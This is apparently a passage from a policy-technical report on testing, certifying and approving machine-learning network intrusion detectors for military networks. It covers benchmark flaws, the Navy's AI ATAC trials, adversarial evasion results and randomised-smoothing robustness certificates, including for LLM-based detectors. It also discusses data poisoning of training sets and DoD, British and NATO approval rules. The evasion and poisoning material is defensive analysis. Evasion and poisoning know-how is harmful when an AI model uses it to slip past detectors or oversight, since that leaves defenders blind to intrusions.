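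*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) is a critique mostly of the first round. McHugh's main complaint was that nobody had shown that the simulated traffic would cause false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real networks carry many malformed packets and sudden floods from faulty software, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included them. The simulated traffic was also very light, probably a few tens of kilobits a second for a base with hundreds of workstations, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits a second. McHugh suggested that realistic volumes might produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day.

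The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Probes were by far the most common attack in practice, but the 1998 data had 64 of them and 114 attacks in which an ordinary user seized full control of a machine. An overall detection rate for that mix would not predict the rate at a real base. Most attacks were aimed at a few machines, so a team could have cut its false alarms by watching only those, although McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

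McHugh also objected to scoring every system by network session. Some detectors judge single packets and others judge long sequences of sessions, so a false-alarm percentage means little unless its denominator is the number of decisions the detector made. This is one reason to count campaigns and alerts per day in the example network's requirement. However, McHugh disliked false alarms per day too, because the figure depends on how busy the network is. That is a sound objection to comparing detectors tested on different networks, but it has less force when the requirement concerns the workload on one network.

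Later researchers found a more basic flaw in the packets' "time to live", a counter that falls by one at each router. FKIE-CAD reports that the counter was always 126 or 253 in malicious traffic and usually 127 or 254 in benign traffic. A learning program could have used this number to tell the two apart without learning anything about attacks.

Lippmann and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They attributed the low false-alarm rates partly to light and steady traffic, and said the volume matched what they had measured on a small base in 1998. Their one check against real-world results was that a detector in use by the Air Force had a false-alarm rate similar to that of a simple reference system on the simulated data. McHugh criticized the evaluation but called it the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison. Alalawi was still using NSL-KDD, a descendant of the 1998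 data set, in 2026.

### The Navy's AI ATAC challenges

Two decades later, the US Navy had Oak Ridge National Laboratory test commercial products in a series of prize competitions called Artificial Intelligence Applications to Autonomous Cybersecurity (AI ATAC). The first competition tested malware detectors, which judge whether a file is malicious. Its methods and some of its lessons also apply to detectors that judge network flows, but its results are not evidence about how those detectors perform.

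In *AI ATAC 1*, Bridges, Weber and colleagues report testing eight tools on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. About 1,000 of the malicious files were new programs that no detector could have seen. For each file and tool, the researchers started a clean virtual machine, delivered the file, waited about 90 seconds, ran the file and waited again. The 800,000 trials would have taken about four and a half years if run one after another. Running about 2,000 at a time cut this to 15 hours per tool.

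| Tools | Malicious files caught | Never-seen programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Four machine-learning entries | 45–51% | 28–46% |
| Two signature-based tools, for comparison | 49% and 65% | about 4% |
| One network-based machine-learning detector | 79% | 59% |
| One vendor's algorithm | 60% | 60% |

The machine-learning tools were far better on new malware, and the signature-based tools did about as well on the rest. *Beyond the Hype*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern with four tools and 3,536 files. In the later study, averages again hid large differences between file types. One entry caught 79% of malicious programs but none of nearly 4,000 malicious PDFs.

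With 50,000 malicious files, chance alone would move a detection rate by less than half a percentage point. The data and test conditions create larger uncertainties. The researchers did not check the labels or confirm that the malware ran properly. They also cut off internet access, which disadvantaged tools that normally query a cloud service. The 1,000 new programs came from a collaboration with one company, so they may resemble each other more than programs from different attackers would.

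Precision was close to 99% or higher for every tool, in large part because the test used an even mix of malicious and benign files. The researchers estimated that only 1.16% of the files on a real computer are malicious. At that prevalence, the published rates imply that one tool's precision would fall from 99% to about 57%, and another's from 99.9% to about 90%.

To rank the tools, Bridges and colleagues converted each result into an estimated cost for one computer over one year. An alert cost $35 to triage, and a confirmed infection cost another $140 to handle. Undetected malware cost more the longer it ran, up to $1,000. They added the price of the tool and the computing power it used, and assumed that the computer received 50,000 files a year.

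A signature-based tool had the lowest cost, at about $206,000 per computer per year, and the best machine-learning entry cost about $291,000. These totals are implausible, since a network of 10,000 computers would lose more than $2 billion a year even with the cheapest tool. The researchers said the figures seemed high, partly because much undetected malware does no harm and defenders would normally block a file everywhere once they had found it on one machine.

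The tools' ranking could be right even if the totals are wrong, but it also depends on a guess. If 1% of malware is new and each undetected new file can cost about $35,500 instead of $1,000, the machine-learning entries begin to beat both signature-based tools. The higher figure is easy to defend for a military network, where new malware may come from a foreign intelligence service. The cost model is most useful for showing which assumption decides the ranking, so that a buyer can debate that assumption instead of relying on a single score.

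The second competition is much closer to network intrusion. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (Nichols, Spakes and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. About a dozen detectors monitored identical copies of the traffic, most after several weeks of training. The background traffic was real and averaged 1.25 gigabits a second, which some tests quadrupled. Professional testers and automated tools attacked about 400 machines the researchers had added to the network, using campaigns of varying subtlety and some attacks that were new to the detectors.

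This design addresses several of McHugh's complaints. The traffic was real and heavy, and the researchers worked to make their own machines indistinguishable from the others so that accidental clues, such as the time-to-live value, would not reveal the attacks. But real background traffic can contain intrusions that nobody has labelled.

The scoring also used campaigns. According to the U.S. Navy, it combined how much of each campaign a tool uncovered, how quickly, and how many true and false alerts the tool raised, all converted into a cost. FireEye won the $500,000 prize in December 2020 with the lowest total. The announcement gave no detection rates, false-alert counts or number of campaigns, and the paper by Nichols and colleagues covers only the design. The public therefore knows which product won the Navy's most realistic test of network detectors, but not what share of the campaigns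 it detected.

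## What robustness proofs guarantee against an adversary

Red-team campaigns measure a detector's average detection rate, but an intruder can choose the version of an attack that the detector handles worst. A detector with a high average may therefore miss every attack by an intruder who knows its weaknesses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, compared random and deliberate changes to flow records of password-guessing attacks on file servers, moving each feature by up to a fifth of its range. Random changes got 31% of the flows past ACID, a neural-network detector. Changes chosen by an algorithm with access to the model got all of the flows past it.

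### Attack tests by category

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of detector against deliberate changes. The June paper has a co-author at the US Military Academy. It uses 1.2 million flows from the Army Cyber Institute's 2023 recordings of connected devices, which Tran and colleagues also used. The detectors were a random forest, an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences) and what the paper calls a convolutional network (CNN), although its layers are ordinary fully connected ones.

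The smallest changes moved each feature by a hundredth of its standard deviation. The one-step attack calculated the changes once, and the 40-step attack kept refining them. The table gives each detector's accuracy.

| Detector | Unaltered flows | Smallest change, one step | Smallest change, 40 steps | Ten times larger, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
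| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

The forest was the most accurate detector before the attacks and the least accurate afterwards. Its accuracy under attack was roughly that of a detector that labels every flow benign, since about 26.9% of the test flows were benign. The drop in performance also varied by category of intrusion, which is what the paper means by categorical robustness. F1 fell by as much as 78% for scanning and other reconnaissance, but by only 0.04% for password guessing under similar changes.

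The forest's collapse may be weaker evidence about real intruders than it seems. The 30 features included each flow's identifier and timestamp, which can reveal which attack the testers were running when they generated the data. A forest that relied on these features could fail after a tiny shift that no intruder would make.

The results also cover only the attacks that Raj and colleagues tried. The CNN's accuracy fell another ten percentage points when the attack took 40 steps instead of one, and a better attack might lower it further. Raj and colleagues also report a robustness score called CLEVER, but acknowledge that it is not a guarantee. They calculate it as the average distance between flows of the same class, so it does not depend on the detector.

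### What a certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated size alters a detector's answer on a given input. For a detector g, an input x and a radius R, it states that

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ < R

Here ‖δ‖ is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature, after scaling the features to comparable units.

Unlike an attack test, a certificate covers attacks within its radius that nobody has invented yet. This matters because stronger attacks have broken many defences that seemed to work (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes certified intrusion detection as the closest model for its own field, because both involve a classifier that adversaries try to fool.

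Exact methods determine whether any change within the radius would alter the answer, but in 2019 they worked only on neural networks of moderate size. Conservative methods are faster but sometimes fail to certify an input even when no harmful change exists, so the lack of a certificate does not prove that a detector is weak.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any model f into a detector g that decides by vote. To classify a flow, g makes many copies of its features and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (the noise level). It then runs f on every copy and returns the most common answer.

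If an attacker shifts the flow by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. When the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues calculated the most it can change by assuming the worst about f. Suppose f calls a share p of the noisy copies malicious. Of all the models that would do so, the most vulnerable has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. After the shift, that model calls this share malicious:

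Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The vote stays malicious while this share is above one half, which holds as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With more than two classes, let p_A be the share of votes for the winner and p_B the share for the runner-up. The certified radius is then

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

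Suppose σ is 0.25 and f classifies 90% of the noisy copies as malicious and 10% as benign. The two inverse-normal terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. If the features are measured in standard deviations, and one standard deviation of flow duration is ten seconds, changing the duration alone by less than 3.2 seconds cannot change the answer. An attacker who changes 14 features equally must move each by at least 0.086 standard deviations to have any chance of changing the answer.

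In practice, the shares come from a sample. If the model classifies 900 of 1,000 copies as malicious, the true share is at least about 87% with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to 0.28. Each certificate then has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On the example network, certifying all 10 million daily flows this way would take 10 billion runs of the model and could produce up to 10,000 wrong certificates a day. A stricter confidence level would reduce the number of errors but would also shrink the radii somewhat.

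The guarantee applies to the vote, so defenders have to deploy the vote, not just the original model. More noise allows larger radii but usually makes the vote less accurate. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on a large collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 67% at a noise level of 0.25 to 44% at a level of 1. The detector abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker may be able to force frequent abstentions, which would add to analysts' workload if they have to review them.

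### Fitting the noise to traffic features

Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature. That suits pixels, but flow features measure different things, so noise that barely affects a byte count may obscure a timing feature. BARS gives each feature its own noise level. It first adjusts the relative levels so that noisy copies fall close to the detector's decision boundary, then scales all the levels together to maximize the average certified radius.

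Wang and colleagues tested BARS on ACID, the anomaly detector Kitsune, and CADE, which looks for traffic unlike any class in its training data. The table shows the certified radius averaged over features and flows, with wrong answers counted as zero.

| Detector and traffic | Ordinary smoothing | BARS |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, benign | 0.195 | 0.421 |
| CADE, benign | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| ACID, benign | 0.312 | 0.484 |
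| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.511 |

BARS certified 10,000 benign flows for CADE in 11 seconds, while one exact method took 97 minutes. Averaging the certified radius over features can make a detector look safer than it is, because an attacker can concentrate on the weakest feature. For one flooding attack on ACID, the average radius was 0.186, but one feature's radius was only 0.052.

For Kitsune, BARS certified only traffic that the detector judged benign. Those certificates guarantee that a small change will not turn a correctly passed flow into a false alarm, but they do not rule out that an intruder could hide an attack by changing it slightly, which is what an intruder would try to do.

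Wang and colleagues also retrained detectors on noisy copies of their data. For the password-guessing attacks, this cut one deliberate attack's success rate from 100% to 40%, but another's only to 85%. Retraining CADE reduced its false-alarm rate on benign flows from 5.0% to 2.8% without adding misses. At that rate, the example network would still get about 280,000 false alerts a day.

### Certifying what an attacker controls

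An attacker controls some features of a flow, such as the size of the packets they send, but not the server's replies. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) therefore added noise only to features that an attacker can set directly. It tested two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which read each flow's features as text. The table shows the share of flows that each model classified correctly with a radius large enough to cover a change of 0.05 in every attacker-controlled feature at once.

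| Dataset | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69% | 55% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 65% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 3% | 4% |

Training with more noisy copies recovered much of the loss on the third dataset. Restricting the noise to attacker-controlled features seems to have mattered less than training the model on the same noise the certificate uses. Noise on an equally large random set of features did almost as well on average.

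Each test certified only 120 to 168 flows, so the 55% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 63%. The roughly 40 benign flows per dataset were too few to show whether a detector meets a limit of one false alarm in 100,000. Certification took one to two hours for each model and dataset, at three noise levels. At that speed, one day of the example network's traffic would take more than two years to certify.

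Other researchers have extended certificates to more kinds of change. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors against combinations of padded packets, delays and inserted dummy packets, and reports much stronger guarantees than earlier methods across six models and two datasets. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a single certificate for inputs that mix continuous and discrete values. Flow records contain both, such as durations and protocol types.

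### Feature changes and real traffic changes

Some small changes in features cannot occur in real traffic. A flow's average packet size equals its total bytes divided by its number of packets, so the average cannot fall while the other two numbers stay the same. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* treats the most critical step in testing network classifiers as generating inputs that mislead the classifier and could occur in real traffic. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their altered records would correspond to broken packets, so their test may exaggerate the danger.

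A robustness proof that covers all small changes to an input also covers the small changes an attacker can make. Including impossible changes therefore leaves the proof valid, although the certified radius may be smaller than necessary.

The opposite case is worse for the defender, because a change that is easy for the intruder to make can change the features a lot. For the malware that contacts its server every 60 seconds, a radius of 0.32 covers intervals between 28 and 92 seconds if one standard deviation of the contact interval is 100 seconds. The intruder may need to change only one setting to make the interval ten minutes, but this moves the feature by 5.4 standard deviations, 17 times the radius. An intruder who signs in with a stolen password instead of using malware may change nearly every feature.

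A change can also fall outside a certificate because it affects features the certificate excludes. Li's certificate for CIC-IDS-2018 excludes timing measures that combine both directions of a connection, because the attacker only partly controls them. But an intruder who delays their own packets changes those measures too, so the certificate does not cover the altered flow, however short the delay. Yan and colleagues' approach is more promising here because it starts from changes to packets.

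### Wrong answers, new flows and poisoned data

A certificate proves only that the model's answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified too. If the model classifies 95% of the noisy copies of a data-theft flow as benign, smoothing at a noise level of 0.25 certifies that wrong label within a radius of 0.41. Certified accuracy, the measure in Li's table, excludes such errors by counting only correct answers, which requires labels. Like ordinary accuracy, it is high for a detector that never raises an alert when most traffic is benign, so testers need to report the figure for malicious flows separately.

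Each certificate covers only the area around one flow that someone has already examined. Certifying the flows from 76 red-team campaigns would prove nothing about a new attack whose flows lie outside those areas. A certificate remains valid for the same flow on another network because it does not depend on the surrounding traffic. Retraining the model invalidates all existing certificates.

The theorem also holds however the model was trained, even on corrupted data. In a poisoning attack, an adversary plants misleading examples in the training data so that the model learns to accept certain attacks. The certificate then proves that the model will keep accepting those attacks after small changes to them.

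Accidental contamination of the training data could also lead to valid certificates for wrong predictions. In the experiment by Medina-Arco and colleagues, KitNET, the detector inside Kitsune, missed almost all botnet attacks after training on data that contained unlabelled botnet traffic. Smoothing that model could have produced valid certificates for many of its misses. Defenders need other evidence that the training data are sound, such as records of where the data came from and who could alter them.

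### What certificates can add to testing

Despite these limits, a certificate can establish that a known attack stays detectable after any change within the radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error. No number of attack tests can establish this, because testing cannot cover every possible small change. With such a certificate, the red team can focus on larger changes and new tools.

Certificates can also help find disguised attacks in live traffic. If the detector classifies a flow as benign with a radius of 0.3, it would also classify every flow within 0.3 of it as benign. So if the flow is a disguised attack that the detector would otherwise have flagged, the intruder must have changed it by more than 0.3. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to botnet traffic by treating flows with a radius below 0.15 as suspicious. The check caught every disguised flow, and about 95% of the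 flows it flagged were disguised. An attacker who knew about the check might respond with larger changes.

Models with similar scores on ordinary metrics can have very different certified radii. Wang and colleagues compared versions of Kitsune built from different numbers of small neural networks, all with an F1 of about 0.98. The average radius was 4.55 with two networks and 0.46 with 32. These radii apply to benign verdicts, so a larger radius means that small changes cause fewer false alarms, but also that the detector is certain to miss attacks over a larger area.

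Comparing detectors by certified radius is fair only if they were certified the same way. With Li's settings of 200 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.25, no radius can exceed 0.456, even if every copy gets the same answer. The median radius was exactly 0.456 for three of the six pairs of model and dataset, so those medians reflect the number of copies as well as the quality of the detector. The choice of noise matters too, since BARS more than doubled Kitsune's average radius in one test without changing the detector. A buyer would need to certify competing detectors with the same feature scaling, noise and number of copies before preferring the one with the larger radius.

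## How defence organisations approve a detector and keep the approval valid

Even with test results and robustness certificates, people must still decide whether to put a detector into service. They often use the word "certification" for three separate decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main evidence | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test verdict | An operational test agency, with the Pentagon's test director overseeing selected programmes | Trials with real users in realistic conditions | Does the detector work well enough for its users? |
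| Authorisation to operate | An authorising official | Security controls, assessments and cyber test results | Is it safe enough to run this software on a defence network? |
| Acceptance | The commander who relies on the network | The test verdict, the authorisation and the needs of the mission | Can operations depend on it? |

When deciding whether to authorise a detector to operate, the official mainly asks whether the software itself is secure, including who can sign in to it, how it protects its data and how quickly its owners fix weaknesses. Authorisation therefore does not show that the detector finds intrusions, since one that never raises an alert could meet all of those requirements. An excellent detector could also fail them because it stores passwords badly.

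*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the officials who grant these authorisations are often generals or civilians of similar rank, and that one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems. According to the brief, each authorisation covers particular people, procedures and technology for a particular mission, so the same software needs a new authorisation if a different unit uses it for something else.

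Carroll also notes that military instructions do not formally recognise the operational user in this process. A commander may therefore know that a detector is authorised without knowing how often it misses intruders. If 20 campaigns begin on a network in a year, a detector that just meets a 90% limit will miss two on average. The commander needs that figure before making plans that depend on the network.

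### The operational test manual

The main American rules for operational tests of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual distinguishes four sets of data:

- Developers train the model on the training set.
- They adjust its settings with a validation set from the same population.
- Developers and testers share a test set, so that both evaluate the model in the same way.
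- Testers withhold an independent test set from the developers. It must represent real operations and include both familiar cases and cases unlike the training data.

The independent set must share no items with the other sets, and testers should add to it over time. Withholding it from developers prevents them from fitting the model to the test. But near-identical flows from one campaign can still end up in both the independent set and another set. This inflated the classifier's results in the Locked Shields study. To prevent it, testers would need to keep all flows from a campaign in the same set.

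Testers must also define what makes a test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and checking whether combinations of features found in the operating environment also occur in the test data. A simple version of that check is

coverage = pairs of feature values found in both live and test data / pairs found in live data

Suppose testers describe each flow by its type of link, the program that sent it and the time of day. They find 120 pairs of values on the live network, such as remote administration over a satellite link, and 114 of them also occur in the test data. Coverage is therefore 95%, which testers can calculate without attack labels. However, if the attacks in the test data cover only 30 of the 120 pairs, the test provides direct evidence about detection for only a quarter of them.

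The manual's requirements continue after the detector enters service. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger new tests. Test organisations must help make sure that someone notices data drift in time, and must support ways to disengage the system, or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode, if it performs badly. Test plans must state when and how often the model trains, including during the test itself. Survivability tests must include evasion and data poisoning.

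These rules address several causes of failure, but the manual sets no minimum detection rate, maximum false-alarm rate, sample size or confidence level. That is understandable, since the manual also covers uncrewed vehicles and missile defence. Each programme must therefore choose its own limits, and one can choose much weaker limits than another.

The manual defines an AI-enabled system's accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions over a specific dataset. This measure favours a detector that never raises an alert, but the manual also calls for precision and recall, which would expose such a detector. It defines recall as the share of all actual attacks in the dataset that the detector catches, so calculating recall requires knowing which items are attacks. The manual gives no procedure for unlabelled data. A programme could therefore follow it while taking all its attack labels from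 an older detector's alerts.

The manual focuses on supervised learning and excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore suits a flow classifier better than AI agents built on language models. It is least helpful for the Army's agents, whose mistakes could be among the most harmful because the Army hopes to let them act with less supervision over time.

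The Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, had not amended the manual by July 2026, according to its *DoW Manuals & Publications*. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry dates from April 2026, lists no change to the parent instruction, 5000.98. The exclusion of generative AI was therefore still in place well after the Army began building its agents.

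### Tests during development

Developmental tests take place while engineers can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government test teams non-binding advice. It concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because small changes in input can alter their output and their behaviour depends in complex ways on the training data. Frequent changes to the system also make it harder to generalise from one test.

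The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start and using mathematical proofs to complement physical tests, a role that robustness certificates could partly fill. It also advises test teams to check that a workable test programme exists for each requirement, not just that the requirement is testable in principle. For example, a requirement to catch 99.9% of campaigns is testable in principle, but demonstrating it would take about 12,000 person-weeks of red-team work, based on the effort assumed earlier.

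The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), manual 5000.103, requires cyber tests before every authorisation decision, and programme managers must give the authorising official all current results. Testers independent of the developers attack the system with techniques that real adversaries use. Test conditions include intermittent and low-bandwidth links, which makes the tests more relevant to deployed units. Where practicable, the people who will operate and defend the system take part.

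Testers may also search the system for existing intrusions before they begin. This would be especially useful for a detector, because an intruder already on the network could contaminate both its training data and the test labels. The manual makes this search optional, and even a careful search can miss an intruder.

The manual lists changes that call for a new assessment of cyber risk, including software releases, new components, new attack techniques and changes to the mission. The list does not name retraining, but a retrained model could reasonably count as a software release or a changed component. To avoid disputes, a programme should specify in advance whether retraining calls for a new assessment.

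These tests mostly examine whether a system can withstand an attack and recover from it. A detector might do well because nobody managed to disable it, yet miss intruders elsewhere on the network. The manual therefore does not let cyber tests replace operational ones. A system also needs some form of authorisation to connect to a network before its final operational test, so an authorising official may have to decide before the results of that test are available.

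Independent scrutiny of the Pentagon's operational tests has decreased. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the test director's office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

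Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and the auditors identified a risk of undocumented faults but did not confirm a case. But staff told the auditors they were now covering more programmes, often outside their own field. This could harm detector programmes that need specialists in both machine learning and network attacks. In August 2026 the Pentagon also stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). This will make it harder for outsiders to check the basis for a favourable verdict.

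### From a fixed term to continuous authorisation

American authorisations have long followed the Risk Management Framework. Its catalogue contains more than 1,000 security controls, of which several hundred typically apply to a military system. Carroll reports that authorisations usually last one to three years, because few organisations carry out the continuous monitoring that the framework requires. Katie Arrington, then the Defense Department's acting chief information officer, compared such an authorisation to a snapshot of software that changes with every patch.

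In September 2025 the Department of Defense announced the *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* to replace its older framework. Each of the construct's five phases corresponds to one or more steps of that framework.

| Phase | Main activity | Older steps |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A team selects functional and security requirements | Prepare, categorise, select |
| Build | Developers implement the requirements | Implement |
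| Test | Assessors examine the system and developers fix weaknesses, with penetration tests for high-risk systems | Assess |
| Onboard | A cybersecurity service provider reviews the risks and connects the system fully or partially | Authorise |
| Operations | Staff monitor risks through automated dashboards and alerts | Monitor |

A system that the department accepts for continuous monitoring can receive a continuous authorisation. Its owners then keep the approval by supplying current evidence instead of waiting for a fixed term to end. If the risk becomes high, a watch officer at the cybersecurity service provider that monitors the network decides whether to disconnect the system.

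Continuous authorisation predates the construct. In 2018 an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run obtained one that covered its process for developing and checking software, so it could release updates without a new approval for each. The department published criteria for all such authorisations in 2024, including continuous monitoring of controls and active cyber defence. Carroll points out that these reforms sped up later updates but did little to make a first authorisation easier to obtain.

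Continuous authorisation would suit a detector that needs frequent retraining, but only if the checks on each release measure detection as well as software security. A new model can pass every vulnerability scan and still detect fewer intrusions than the old one. A dashboard cannot replace the detection checks, because it can display outages, alert counts and changes in traffic but not missed attacks.

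Cybersecurity service providers need their own approval. Edwards (2026), in *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*, reports that a July 2026 policy allows them up to 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to US Cyber Command. On the example network, if the detector meets its 24-hour limit and the provider meets its 72-hour limit, triage could still end four days after an intruder's first malicious flow. Certifying the two separately therefore does not ensure that together they respond fast enough.

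### The dispute over speed

Carroll argues that slow authorisation is itself a danger, because it keeps useful software and security fixes from the people who need them. The strongest point is that an official who approves a system may be blamed for a later breach, but had little to fear from delaying approval. That was true at least until Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which set mandatory timelines, required written reasons for delays and created a way to appeal.

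The evidence on how long approvals take is weaker. Carroll found no baseline data for the whole process or its stages. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found that some took up to 36 months, but this is only one firm's experience, and people measure from different starting points. Carroll's own example, a drone programme, is realistic but hypothetical. The delays are probably real, given how many people describe them, but nobody can say how much time a particular reform would save.

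Delaying approval does measurable harm if a detector's performance declines with age. A detector that starts with a 95% detection rate and loses 1% of its current rate each month falls to 84% after a year and 66% after three. A long approval process could therefore admit a detector that became unreliable while awaiting approval.

Brian Hermann of the Defense Information Systems Agency wants software to take over 75% to 80% of defensive operators' routine work, and thinks that defenders facing AI-driven attacks will need AI that makes some decisions immediately. But MeriTalk reports that he also asked how the Department of Defense could be confident that these would be "accredited decisions", and that adversaries had not hijacked the system making them. An adversary who poisoned the AI's data could influence its response.

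Carroll's complaint is mostly about permission to run software, while Hermann is mostly discussing permission for software to act. A department could let software run quickly but take longer to let it act. Hermann suggests something similar, in which people approve each response rule the AI proposes until they are comfortable letting some rules take effect immediately. But comfort is a poor measure, because analysts who have approved 200 harmless rules in a row may stop reading them carefully. The step to automatic action should instead depend on a measured rate of wrongful blocks.

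The two positions do conflict over reuse. Carroll proposes that a valid authorisation from one part of the department should let other services field the same system by default, with exceptions for certain high-risk missions. This makes good sense for evidence that a program encrypts data or checks passwords properly, which largely carries over to other networks, but a detection rate measured at headquarters does not carry over to a brigade in the field. If officials treated both kinds of evidence alike, faster reuse would spread a detector to networks where nobody had measured how many attacks it missed.

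Carroll also proposes having AI red teams attack a system continuously once it meets its critical security controls, instead of having assessors work through the remaining controls as a checklist. This could help both sides. Every attack would come with a reliable label, so detector teams could, with little extra work, record which ones raised an alert. However, a detector trained on these attacks might learn to recognise the red team instead of intruders. Teams would have to keep some attacks out of the training data, and people would still have to devise others.

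### British and NATO approaches

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive covers AI across defence and puts more weight than the American manual on responsibility within each organisation, where a Responsible AI Senior Officer oversees how staff apply the ministry's ethical principles. The American manual gives more detail about test data. The British directive makes it clearer whom to ask when a system's risks change, but that officer still needs evidence about the attacks a detector misses on a particular network, which a general directive cannot supply.

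In 2022 NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board and gave it the early task of developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The standard was to build on six principles that NATO adopted in 2021, including reliability, traceability and governability, which includes being able to switch a system off. A shared certificate could save a supplier from explaining its development process to every ally. It would be much weaker evidence of a detection rate, because two allies' networks can differ as much as those of a headquarters and a field unit.

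### An assurance case for the example network

An assurance case can bring these separate approvals together. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. In this framework, a system counts as assured only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the case's main claim and have accepted the case. This gives the commander a formal place in the decision if the programme lists the commander as a stakeholder.

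Under the framework, developers choose the claims, agree on how stakeholders will judge them, gather evidence and then keep the case up to date. The framework sets no performance limits of its own. Developers must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

Suppose the example detector has caught 74 of 76 red-team campaigns, and the upper limit for its average number of false alerts, estimated from 60 sampled days, is 85 a day. A short assurance case for using it over the next year could have four claims.

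| Claim | Evidence | Assumption without adequate support |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** it alerts on at least 90% of campaigns within 24 hours | 74 of 76 red-team campaigns caught | Real intruders use a similar mix of methods. Incomplete labels hide the intruders nobody caught. |
| **False alarms:** it raises no more than 100 false alerts a day on average | An upper limit of 85 from 60 varied days | The coming year will resemble those days. A shift in traffic could cause many more alerts. |
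| **Domain:** the test results apply to the network it protects | The same sensors, features and mix of traffic | Traffic that looks the same is still equally likely to be harmless. Unlabelled traffic cannot confirm this. |
| **Change:** staff will notice if it stops meeting a limit | Drift alarms, alert counts and a record of every model version | A fall in detection will leave some visible sign. Missed attacks may leave none. |

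The false-alarm claim has the best support because staff can keep checking it from the alerts. The detection claim is harder to maintain because a month with no detected intrusions could mean either that no intruders came or that the detector missed them.

Even if a reviewer gives each of the four claims a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%. The reviewer must also decide whether 95% is justified for the domain and change claims, which have no test as direct as the red-team campaigns.

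An assurance case can make weak evidence look better organised than it is. The people who write it usually want the system approved, so they may not look hard for reasons to reject it. Someone outside the programme should therefore try to show how each claim could be false even if all its evidence is true. For example, the detection claim could be false if an intruder used an administrator's own tools in a way that the red team did not try.

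### Conditions of approval

An approval can limit how much depends on these gaps, which more argument will not close. American rules already allow an authorisation to operate "with conditions". For the example network, the official and the commander could agree on the following conditions.

| Condition | Terms for the example network |
|---|---|
| Named domains | The headquarters network only, with its present sensors and types of link |
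| Expiry date | A fixed date, counted from the day developers froze the model |
| Random audits | Monthly checks of random alerts, silent flows and machines |
| Repeated red-team attacks | Six new campaigns a month |
| Fallback | Signature-based tools that run at all times and can take over |
| Retesting | New evidence before any retrained model replaces the old one |

An approval should describe the domain it covers in terms that staff can check, because a network can change while keeping its name. If the headquarters adds a satellite link or takes over another unit's traffic, the approval should not cover the new traffic until someone has tested the detector on it. Until then, the detector could still raise alerts on that traffic for analysts to review. Alert counts might show within weeks that it stays below its limit on false alerts, but the organisation should not let it block traffic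 without evidence of how well it detects attacks and how often it would block legitimate traffic.

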